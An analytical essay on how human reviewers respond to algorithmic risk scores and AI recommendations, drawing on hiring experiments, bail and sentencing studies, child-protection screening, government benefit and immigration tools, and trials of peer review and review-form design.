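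The design made it easy to follow the AI, though. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. A participant who accepted both recommended white candidates therefore counted as favouring white candidates, even if they had no opinion about race. The 90 per cent is the probability of such a two-to-one choice, not the share of all recommendations that participants accepted.

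Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 of the original 2,300 choices, after removing trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate and others in which the AI's recommendations contained an error. The main effect is much too large for these exclusions to explain, but some of the smaller effects are less certain.

One experiment used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, to see whether participants linked white people with high status more readily than other groups. Some participants took the test before they screened résumés and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who contradicted the stereotype, such as Black men for high-status jobs. The effect of task order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between two particular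 groups was significant. Participants' scores on the association test didn't help to predict their decisions. If taking the test had any effect, it may have been because it reminded people about race just before they chose.

### When the AI shares its user's gender bias

In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) tested whether a biased AI seems fairer to people who share its bias. They ran two experiments with 280 lay people in total. Half judged whether people were eligible for credit, and half predicted whether offenders would commit another crime within two years. Each person judged ten profiles, five of men and five of women. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer.

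One AI gave the favourable result to 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, while the other gave it to 40 per cent of each. Both were right in 80 per cent of cases, so accuracy could not explain why people preferred one to the other.

The researchers measured in two ways how closely a person's first answers matched the AI's. If *a* is the AI's acceptance rate and *h* is the human's, with M for men and W for women, the first measure compares the rates themselves:

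rate match = 1 − ½(|*a*_M − *h*_M| + |*a*_W − *h*_W|)

The second compares only the gaps between men and women:

gap match = 1 − ½|(*a*_M − *a*_W) − (*h*_M − *h*_W)|

People with a higher rate match thought the AI fairer and overrode it less, in both experiments. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people will probably override an AI whose gender bias differs from their own. But the rate match also depends on how generous somebody is, as three invented users of the biased AI show:

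| User | Accepts men | Accepts women | Rate match | Gap match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the AI | 60% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same bias, more generous | 80% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| No gender bias | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The generous user and the unbiased user have the same rate match, although the generous user shares the AI's gender bias exactly and the unbiased user does not share it at all. They differ only in gap match, which had no significant effect on overrides in either experiment. With about 130 people in each analysis, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, but their results do not show that a shared gender bias affected overrides.

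The method also creates part of the link between acceptance rates and overrides. If the AI accepts three of the five men and a user accepts four, they must disagree about at least one man before the user sees any advice. The researchers counted an override whenever the user's final answer differed from the AI's. A user who ignored the AI would therefore produce the same pattern as one who overrode it because its bias differed from their own.

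The results for fairness are firmer, at least for offenders, where people whose gap was close to the AI's rated it as fairer. In both experiments, people whose gap differed from the AI's in their first answers tended to have a different gap in their final answers too. An AI that treats men and women equally may therefore have little effect on someone who does not. Similarly, the fair AI in the European experiment did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans.

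### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which difference matters most.

| Experiment | Who decided | Could an answer be right or wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Yes, by sums solved or money returned | Little reliance, but biased advice shifted outcomes |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, experiments 1 and 2 | Citizens | Other evidence contradicted the advice | No automation bias; selective adherence in the second |
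| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, experiment 3 | Civil servants | Other evidence contradicted the advice | Neither bias |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Only by professional intuition | Officers followed advice that confirmed their view |
| Wilson and colleagues | The public | No, four candidates were equally good | Very close adherence to biased advice |
| Zipperling and colleagues | The public | Yes, but the analysis left accuracy out | Fewer overrides where acceptance rates matched |

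The results most plausibly differ because only some reviewers had a reason to doubt the advice. Wilson's participants had four minutes and equally good candidates, so they had no reason to reject a recommendation unless they noticed its racial pattern, which is hard to see in a single trial with only two recommended candidates. In the Dutch teacher experiments, other evidence contradicted the prediction, and people did not defer to the algorithm more than to an expert. The police officers had their own idea of where a suspect would run.

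The European experiment fits this explanation less well. Its professionals could see real differences between applicants but chose no better than chance, and they still rejected advice that would have earned them more. They had just written down what they valued in an applicant and may have felt committed to it. They also received no feedback showing how poorly they were doing.

Financial incentives do not explain the difference between these results. The European professionals had a financial reason to follow the AI but seldom did, while Wilson's participants followed it closely even though they earned the same $8.65 whatever they chose. Neither experiment put anyone's career or liberty at stake. A police officer who might later have to justify ignoring an AI's warning could defer to it more than these results suggest, or check it more carefully.

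Expertise alone does not explain why some participants resisted the AI. The professionals and police officers resisted it and Wilson's lay participants did not, but the Dutch citizens resisted it too. The professionals in the European experiment chose no better than chance, so their resistance is a poor sign of skill.

The headline figures also measure different things, which explains part of the gap between them. The 55 per cent figure is based on single choices between two people who differed. The 90 per cent figure is how often one group came out ahead when people of equal merit were compared and ties were not allowed. The figures therefore do not show that Americans trust AI nearly twice as much as Europeans do.

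The AI advice in these experiments was also simple by current standards. Participants saw grades, locations or yes-or-no recommendations, sometimes with a short explanation. Language models can now write a full argument for a decision and answer objections to it, which might persuade the kind of reviewer who ignored the simpler advice.

### A hiring choice is not a finding of breach

An employer choosing between two suitable applicants may usually pick either for any reason the law does not forbid. Neither the employer nor a lender choosing between two people is deciding whether anyone has broken the law. A benefits officer who reviews a flag has less freedom and must apply the legal test to a claimant who is not competing with anyone.

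Hiring experiments can show that gender or race influenced a set of choices. This is evidence of reviewer bias, because discrimination law generally forbids employers to use either. The experiments cannot show that a reviewer misapplied a legal test, because the participants had none to apply. Experiments on reoffending have the same limit, because participants predict whether an offender will commit another crime in the next two years and do not decide what the person has already done.

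This limits how far the results apply to enforcement. In the benefit scheme described earlier, the file contained a declaration dated 21 days after the payment, and the law allowed 30. Wilson's participants had nothing comparable that could prove the AI wrong, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many officers would confirm that flag. It is more relevant to a claim of "good cause" for lateness, where the file might support either answer and a high risk score could sway the officer. The AI might then have considerable influence, though an officer who has to give reasons and may face an appeal is still in a different position from someone who screens résumés for $8.65.

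The Dutch teacher experiments are closer to reviewing a flag, because participants weighed a prediction against contrary evidence about one person. But they were judging performance rather than a breach. None of these researchers ran a direct test, which would give caseworkers versions of the same flagged benefit file with different scores and surnames. Records of real decisions involve real legal standards, but they seldom show what the same reviewer would have decided without the AI recommendation.

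## What do the records of courts and agencies show?

American courts have used risk scores long enough to leave records of tens of thousands of real decisions. These records don't show how a judge would have decided the same case with a different score or no score. Researchers therefore look for situations where chance or an administrative rule led courts to treat similar defendants differently, for instance where a court assigns judges in rotation or shows them a recommendation only when the score is below a cutoff.

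Most of the tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the subject of several of these studies, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal risk tool in use that relied on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This evidence is therefore about how people respond to a number or a one-line recommendation, and many fraud flags take the same form.

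### Recommendations that reduce blame

Judges in Kentucky had long seen risk scores when they set bail. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a fixed cut-off, as the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous explains in *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Defendants just above and just below the cut-off posed almost the same risk. Judges already knew both groups' scores, so the recommendations gave them no new facts about the defendants.

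Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed official advice has some protection from blame that a judge who ignored it lacks.

It is unclear whether this is automation bias. A state may lawfully tell its judges which outcome it prefers in ordinary cases, and a judge can give that preference some weight without misusing the tool. But a judge who releases someone mainly because the blame will fall elsewhere is acting on a legally irrelevant factor. Albright's results are consistent with that motive but do not prove it, and they also fit the earlier suggestion that a benefits officer might confirm a score of 91 without believing it.

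*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports a similar pattern among bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their earlier behavior. The share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

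In Virginia, a risk score seems to have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. The state introduced the score for sex offenders, and it could only justify longer sentences. Average sentences still fell, because reductions for low scorers outweighed increases for high scorers. In interviews for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than jailing someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score gives the judge a second opinion to cite later, but they concede that other explanations are possible.

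### Which defendants receive mercy in Virginia

Virginia also introduced a score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges made the final decision. To test whether the score affected those decisions, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and just below the low-risk cutoff. Those who barely qualified for an alternative to jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

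The departures followed a pattern, and Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article shows which traits went with longer or shorter sentences among people with the same risk score. The table converts their logarithmic figures into percentages. The last column compares people who also had the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, the same judge and the same score on a second, more detailed risk measure that the researchers built.

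| Trait | Sentence at the same risk score | With the further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (could be chance) | 7% shorter |

Judges gave young defendants a discount even though young people reoffend more and therefore receive high scores from the tool. Most of this discount remains after all the controls are applied. Criminal courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, since teenagers and young adults are less culpable and prison may do them more harm. The tool measured only risk, but a sentencing judge may also weigh culpability. A judge who overrides the score for that reason has not misunderstood it and is exercising lawful discretion, even if the override raises the crime rate.

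Race is different, because no sentencing law allows it to count. About half of the gap disappears with the further controls. The remaining 13 per cent can't come from differences in reoffending captured by the researchers' risk measure, because that measure included race as a predictor. It could still reflect features of the cases that are missing from the data, so it doesn't prove prejudice in any particular sentence. But it is what one would expect if some judges held race against defendants.

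Researchers disagree about where the racial gap arises. In their 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants jail than white ones when the score was high, while the difference among low scorers could have been due to chance. Yi-Jen Ho examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the same state and found the gap among low scorers. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges disproportionately refused the recommended alternatives to jail when the defendant was Black. Black offenders received these alternatives about 6 per cent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Either pattern would be selective adherence, because judges gave the same score different weight depending on the defendant's race.

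Ho also argues that judges should follow the tool more often. When the tool and the judge both chose an alternative to jail, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended. When the tool recommended an alternative and the judge chose jail, almost 26 per cent did. This comparison can't support the conclusion by itself, because judges may have jailed people who looked more dangerous on facts that the tool ignored. If so, the higher rate would be evidence that the judges were right about them. Jail might also have made people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac looked for such an effect in Virginia and found none.

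In the final version of their article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration after the tool was introduced. If judges had always followed the score, fewer people would have gone to jail, but the young would have fared worse. In the 2019 simulation, full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by 15 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 4 points.

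The score also predicted new felonies poorly. In a pair of Virginia offenders, one who later committed another felony and one who did not, the first had the higher score only about 58 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50. The researchers' more elaborate measure reached 59. Judges relied on the tool less over time, and they may have had good reason to, given how weak it was.

### The few judges whose overrides help

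Sentencing has several lawful aims, so a judge may be right to depart from the risk score for reasons unrelated to risk. Departures are easier to assess in bail decisions. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the law allowed bail judges to consider a fact only if it was relevant to whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

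Before each hearing, the judge received a short report. It contained a recommendation, two risk scores from 1 to 6 and the facts behind them. It also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's race, address and a detailed description of the charge. In about a tenth of cases, a court officer had added a warning, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges usually decided from this report, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judge had seen.

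Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 10 of the 80 defendants whom the algorithm ranks as safest would have done so, the judge chose less well than the algorithm, regardless of whether 80 was the right number to release.

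Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the court's rota to estimate it. The court assigned judges to shifts in a way that was close to random, so all of them saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate misconduct for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges had detained.

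By that measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and their decisions increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 40 to 97 per cent. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

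The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as the worse judges did. Years of experience, party, sex, race and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it. Skill seemed to last, because a judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict those in the second.

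The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people with a violent charge or an officer's warning, which were strong signs of risk. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones also gave more weight to the defendant's race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money. Because so few judges answered, the difference on race and other personal traits is only just distinguishable from chance.

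Judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on bail. Over the following four shifts, the share of unrelated defendants they released was 5.4 percentage points lower, although the case gave no information about those defendants and a different judge had usually granted the earlier release. The better judges did not react. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants, but for white defendants they fell by no more than chance would explain. The effect disappeared after about four shifts, and misconduct barely changed.

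Part of this is noise, but because it affects almost only non-white defendants, it is also reviewer bias. The algorithm gave the same recommendation before and after the shocking case, so the bias could affect decisions only because judges were free to override the recommendation.

The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer across racial groups. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and found that about a third of the judges had a smaller gap in release rates than the algorithm alone would have produced. An effort to treat defendants more equally therefore does not explain the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

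### A randomised trial

The most direct way to learn how a score affects a judge's decisions is to randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees it. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with the PSA in a randomized trial of 1,891 cases in Wisconsin. The judge made the decision in every case.

The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who then misbehaved. When judges saw the score, their decisions matched its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this was also true within each sex and across racial groups.

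The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure deference, because a judge who never saw the score would also have agreed with it in many cases. Both would release a first offender with a minor charge, for example. Only a difference between the two groups of cases can show influence, and the difference in errors was too small for the trial to detect. If about half the cases were in each group and roughly 30 per cent of defendants misbehaved, the trial could have missed a change of up to about 4 percentage points.

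An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. This would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. The evidence was only suggestive, and the later finding on errors gives no reason to think the effect was large.

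Ben-Michael and Imai also found that the PSA and a large language model, each used without the judge, made more mistakes than the judge did. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it. This result is compatible with the finding that 90 per cent of bail judges do worse than an algorithm, because Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before they compared anybody. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend the wrong treatment if somebody sets its cut-off too low. The two places also used different tools, and the mid-Atlantic city had developed and tested its tool on its own defendants.

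More trial evidence is coming. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and uses generative AI to account for police officers' sworn statements about each arrest. Those statements may contain some of the facts that make a judge's override reasonable, and earlier studies could seldom include them.

### Do judges trust scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this research and conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and that judges do not use scores as a mental shortcut. They cite the high override rates, the trial's lack of effect and the score's declining influence in Virginia. They think this should calm lawyers' fears about automation bias.

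That is a fair reading of the averages for American criminal judges, but much of the research is poor, and better evidence could change the conclusion. A 2019 meta-analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found somewhat less incarceration where courts had adopted risk tools, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The conclusion is weaker for individual decisions, since a judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept the ones that are wrong. Kentucky also fits the review's conclusion poorly, because judges there changed their decisions in response to a recommendation that added no information. The defendant's liberty depended on a line in a table even if the judges did this to protect themselves and not as a mental shortcut.

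Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covers only criminal justice, so it gives little reason for confidence that its conclusion applies to a welfare office. Judges are independent and nobody disciplines them for departing from a score, whereas a benefits officer has a manager, a queue of cases and perhaps a target. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice.

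If judges do not defer to scores very much, the more common problem in these records is what they rely on instead. Most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions less accurate, and in Virginia departures from the scores favoured white defendants. An authority that checks only for rubber-stamping would miss both problems.

### Child-protection staff who corrected the machine

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the child's future risk, based on public records. Staff also have the caller's account, which the tool does not use.

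For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and described the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff responded to the tool in general, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

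This comes close to a natural test of automation bias, because staff who trusted the scores blindly would have followed wrong ones as readily as right ones. They presumably noticed when a score didn't fit what the caller had told them or what they found in the family's records. But the comparison is limited because a "wrong" score here is one that the tool would not have given with the right data, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. Staff may also be better at spotting a glaring mismatch than a small, steady bias that affects every score.

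Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied that kind of bias in the same county in 2022. They compared four years of staff decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. The tool alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. Staff reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, staff said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for information the tool did not have.

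The results on accuracy were more mixed, and a smaller gap does not guarantee more accurate decisions, since a child who needs help loses out if staff screen out the report. Still, the staff moved in the opposite direction from Virginia's judges. One plausible reason is that they had useful information that the tool lacked and knew some of its weaknesses. Both studies concern one county and one tool, so they show that reviewers can correct a machine, but not how often reviewers elsewhere do.

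### Dutch student grants

Enforcement agencies publish much less than courts do. In its 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that people often do not know when AI is being used in ways that affect them. Someone who doesn't know about a score can hardly challenge it. Most of what is public about the next three cases came out through journalists, campaigners and official inquiries.

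The Dutch agency DUO pays student grants, which are higher for students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to find students who claimed the higher grant while living at home. Its simple rules assigned a higher risk to students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and an investigation could include a home visit.

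The profile did not include ethnicity or nationality, but students with a migration background are more common in vocational education and more often live near their parents, so the checks fell on them disproportionately. The accountancy firm PwC investigated and concluded in 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and the education minister apologised. DUO had already stopped using the profile. Later that year the government announced that it would return about €61 million to more than 10,000 students, because it considered the evidence against them unlawfully obtained.

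The profile could have produced unequal outcomes in this case even if no employee was prejudiced. Suppose it marks 100 of 1,000 students in one group as high risk, and 50 of 1,000 in another. If staff are even-handed and visit half of the marked students in each group, they will visit 50 and 25, so the two-to-one gap remains. Prejudiced staff could widen the gap, and no one could tell from the final totals alone how much of it came from them. But fair staff could not have closed it by treating each file on its merits, because the list they worked from was already skewed.

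### Britain's benefits model

The model that alerts British benefits staff to risky requests for Universal Credit advances raises a similar problem. The Department for Work and Pensions examined the model's fairness in February 2024, and the campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that officials had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to claimants' age, disability, marital status and nationality. They had not run the same analysis for race or sex, among other characteristics.

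Such a disparity does not prove discrimination, because fraud rates may differ between age groups, for example. The ministry saw no immediate concern of discrimination or unfair treatment, relying on the fact that a member of staff always makes the final decision. It kept the model in use.

That defence assumes that the reviewers remove any unfairness the model introduces. They might, as the staff in Allegheny County partly did, but neither the ministry's count of rejected requests nor the mere presence of a human can establish that they do. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had refused to accept a human's presence as a substitute for testing the software. Even if the reviewer is careful, an honest claimant whose request the model flags has to wait longer than one whose request it passes over, for an advance meant for people who cannot wait.

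### The Home Office's immigration tool

In November 2024, the campaign group Privacy International published documents it had spent months obtaining about a Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. The tool uses personal data held by the immigration authorities to recommend cases for action, including removing people from the country. An official reviews each recommendation.

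According to the documents, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation and tick boxes for the reasons, but they need not explain why they accept one. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, that it only helps staff prioritise their work, and that a caseworker looks at every recommendation individually. If that description is right, the tool is not AI in the stricter sense, but its reviewers face the same choice as reviewers of AI outputs.

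The documents show how the screen works, but not how officials respond to it or whether they treat some nationalities differently. It is still reasonable to worry that officials agree with it too readily. Kentucky's judges moved towards the option that was easier to defend, and agreeing with the screen is both easier to defend and quicker. But Allegheny's staff overrode faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission, so extra work does not always stop people from disagreeing.

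The design also affects what anyone can find out later, because officials must record a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. If an official rejects a recommendation because she feels sorry for a family, a manager can question the reason she put on file. But the manager would find no reason on file if her colleague accepted one because he distrusts people from a certain country or wants to finish work for the day.

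## Which changes to the review process reduce bias?

The Home Office could ask its officials to explain why they accept a recommendation, as well as why they reject one. An agency can also change what its reviewers see and in what order, the form they fill in, their training, and the number of files they must finish in a day. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on students, paid volunteers and medical staff. The best test on people who enforce the law involved restaurant inspectors in and around Seattle. It did not use AI, but it directly examined whether officials apply the same legal code in the same way.

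### Two inspectors in one kitchen

The health department of Seattle and King County inspects about 11,000 food businesses. When residents petitioned for a better public rating system, restaurant owners and inspectors worried that a rating would depend on which inspector visited. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who ran the county's food programme, set up a randomised trial. Ho describes it in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017).

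Half the inspectors, chosen at random, did peer review, while the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. According to Elias's slides, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (2017), the pairs visited restaurants outside either inspector's usual area and took turns to lead. According to the county's own account, Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), each inspector filled in a separate form, and the two then compared their answers. The group also met every week to discuss the rules that had caused the most trouble, and the county turned the results into training and written guidance.

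Pairs of inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed in 60 per cent of joint inspections. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that inspectors disagreed even when they gave the same assessment of how risky the food was. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched the same Caesar dressing being made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. The 60 per cent refers to whole inspections, not individual rules. If a form had 20 major items and two inspectors agreed on each of them 95.5 per cent of the time, they would differ on at least one item in 60 per cent of their forms.

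The more important result comes from over 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups did alone. Peer review led inspectors to find and score 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Ho writes in the *Boston Review* that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone. Suppose a lenient inspector finds 2 violations per visit and a strict one finds 6. If the lenient one moves up to 3.5 and the strict one stays at 6, the average rises by 19 per cent (from 4 to 4.75) and the gap falls from 4 to 2.5.

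Nobody knew the correct answer for each kitchen, so the trial can't show that the extra citations were right. The lenient inspectors may have learned the code better, or they may have moved towards their stricter colleagues. The trial covered 28,000 inspections, but the reliability of a comparison between inspectors depends on the number of inspectors, which was far smaller, so Ho had good reason to use the cautious word "appeared". The trial also tested joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance as one package, so it can't show which of them caused the change.

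The trial measured noise and differences in strictness, but not prejudice. If two inspectors both distrust immigrant-owned restaurants, their forms will match and they will have no differences to discuss. Peer review can expose a prejudice that only one inspector has, so it is more useful in a mixed workforce.

Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained after the trial. In a later experiment, the county introduced its public ratings in phases and sent independent contractors to observe kitchens without reporting to the owners. Once ratings were in force, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although the contractors saw no matching improvement. Even after peer review, inspectors seem to have become more lenient when a citation could hurt a restaurant's public rating, much as people in the dog experiment were less willing to call a dog large when they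 knew the rule.

Staff had feared that colleagues would criticise one another, and one had described an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture", but most of the comments Ho and Elias quote are enthusiastic. Several inspectors learned from a colleague with 18 years' experience to ask delis to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside. Elias estimates that the permanent version of the programme takes an extra 44 hours of an inspector's 2,080-hour year, or about 2 per cent. The county now requires all food inspectors to take part every month or two.

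An agency that reviews AI outputs could copy this quite cheaply, since two officers can open the same flagged file at their own desks. Federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn tried something similar in the 1960s, meeting weekly to discuss sentences before imposing them. One judge reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases, but there was no comparison group, and a changed sentence is not necessarily a better one. Peer review by outsiders looks less promising. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (2020) reports a randomised trial in which scientists reviewed patent applications, with weaker results and higher costs than expected.

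### Quality review for America's veterans

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals by veterans who have been refused disability pay and other benefits. For nearly 15 years it picked 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time lawyers. A lawyer who found a legal error wrote the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

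The lawyers read a random selection of drafts, so *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare reviewed with unreviewed drafts among nearly 600,000 cases. It found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

They attribute this failure to a conflict between the two aims. When a lawyer recorded an error, it might help a veteran, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board published as evidence of its success. The Board decided what counted as an error, and a narrow definition kept the rate high. In Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019), co-author David Ames, who had worked at the Board, says that its lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

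The Board claimed 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62 per cent, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute. At that rate, the lawyers would find errors in 6 per cent of the drafts they read. Out of every 1,000 drafts, they would read between 50 and 100 and send back between 3 and 6. So few corrections could hardly change the Board's overall record, unless judges applied the lessons to their other cases. (A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed drafts would miss such lessons, because they would improve both.)

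The Board still checks a monthly random sample for errors that it defines itself. It also monitors what happens to its decisions in court, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors.

In King County, the two inspectors formed their opinions separately and the department used their disagreements to find unclear rules, whereas the Board's lawyers started from a finished draft and their findings counted towards a performance score. In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) reviewed the research on such programmes and concluded that peer review and monitoring during the work succeed more often than audits and appeals afterwards, though they found few rigorous studies. Early timing alone is not enough, because the Board's lawyers also intervened before a decision went out.

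The Board was right to choose drafts at random. *Higher Bar or Obstacle Course?* describes a large British public body that reviewed only projects above a certain size, so staff adjusted the sizes of their projects to avoid review. An agency that double-checks only files with a score above 90, or only decisions that override the AI, gives its officers a similar way to avoid review.

### A finding on each condition

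In King County's training sessions, inspectors filled in a worksheet that listed each condition of a rule beside the discretion they had in applying it. One rule lets a kitchen keep food without heating or cooling it if five conditions hold. The food must be in active use or ready to eat, the kitchen must have written procedures, the food must start at a safe temperature, someone must mark it, and the kitchen must serve it or throw it away within four hours. An inspector may decide how to check the starting temperature, but she has no discretion over the four-hour limit.

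Such a form should stop reviewers from letting a good general impression make up for a missing condition. In one exercise, a shop has written procedures and labels its wraps properly, but leaves some on the table past the four-hour limit. This is a violation, however well organised the shop looks. In another, a restaurant labels its meat correctly but can't find its written procedures. The model answer lets the inspector pass it the first time and check again on the next visit. That is more lenient than the worksheet's own rule, which allows discretion only over how detailed the procedures are, so even people who design such forms find it hard to stick to them.

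The evidence for forms is mixed. Separate questions made lay people more consistent in the German hate-speech exercise. But when King County put about half of its food inspection items on a simple checklist in 2005 and left inspectors to recall the rest, the checklist had no detectable effect on what they cited (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018, *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*).

A checklist reminds an inspector that a rule exists but doesn't specify what satisfies it. The form therefore needs to include the evidence behind each finding, such as the date on a declaration and the number of days since payment. This will still fail where a condition is as vague as "good cause", and asking separate factual questions may raise the number of breaches found.

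### Judging before the AI does

A reviewer who records her own view before she sees the AI output can't simply adopt the output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea on 199 people who chose an ingredient to replace in photographed meals to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to answer first and could then change their answers. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation.

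The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least popular. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so the officers in an agency who most need help may benefit least.

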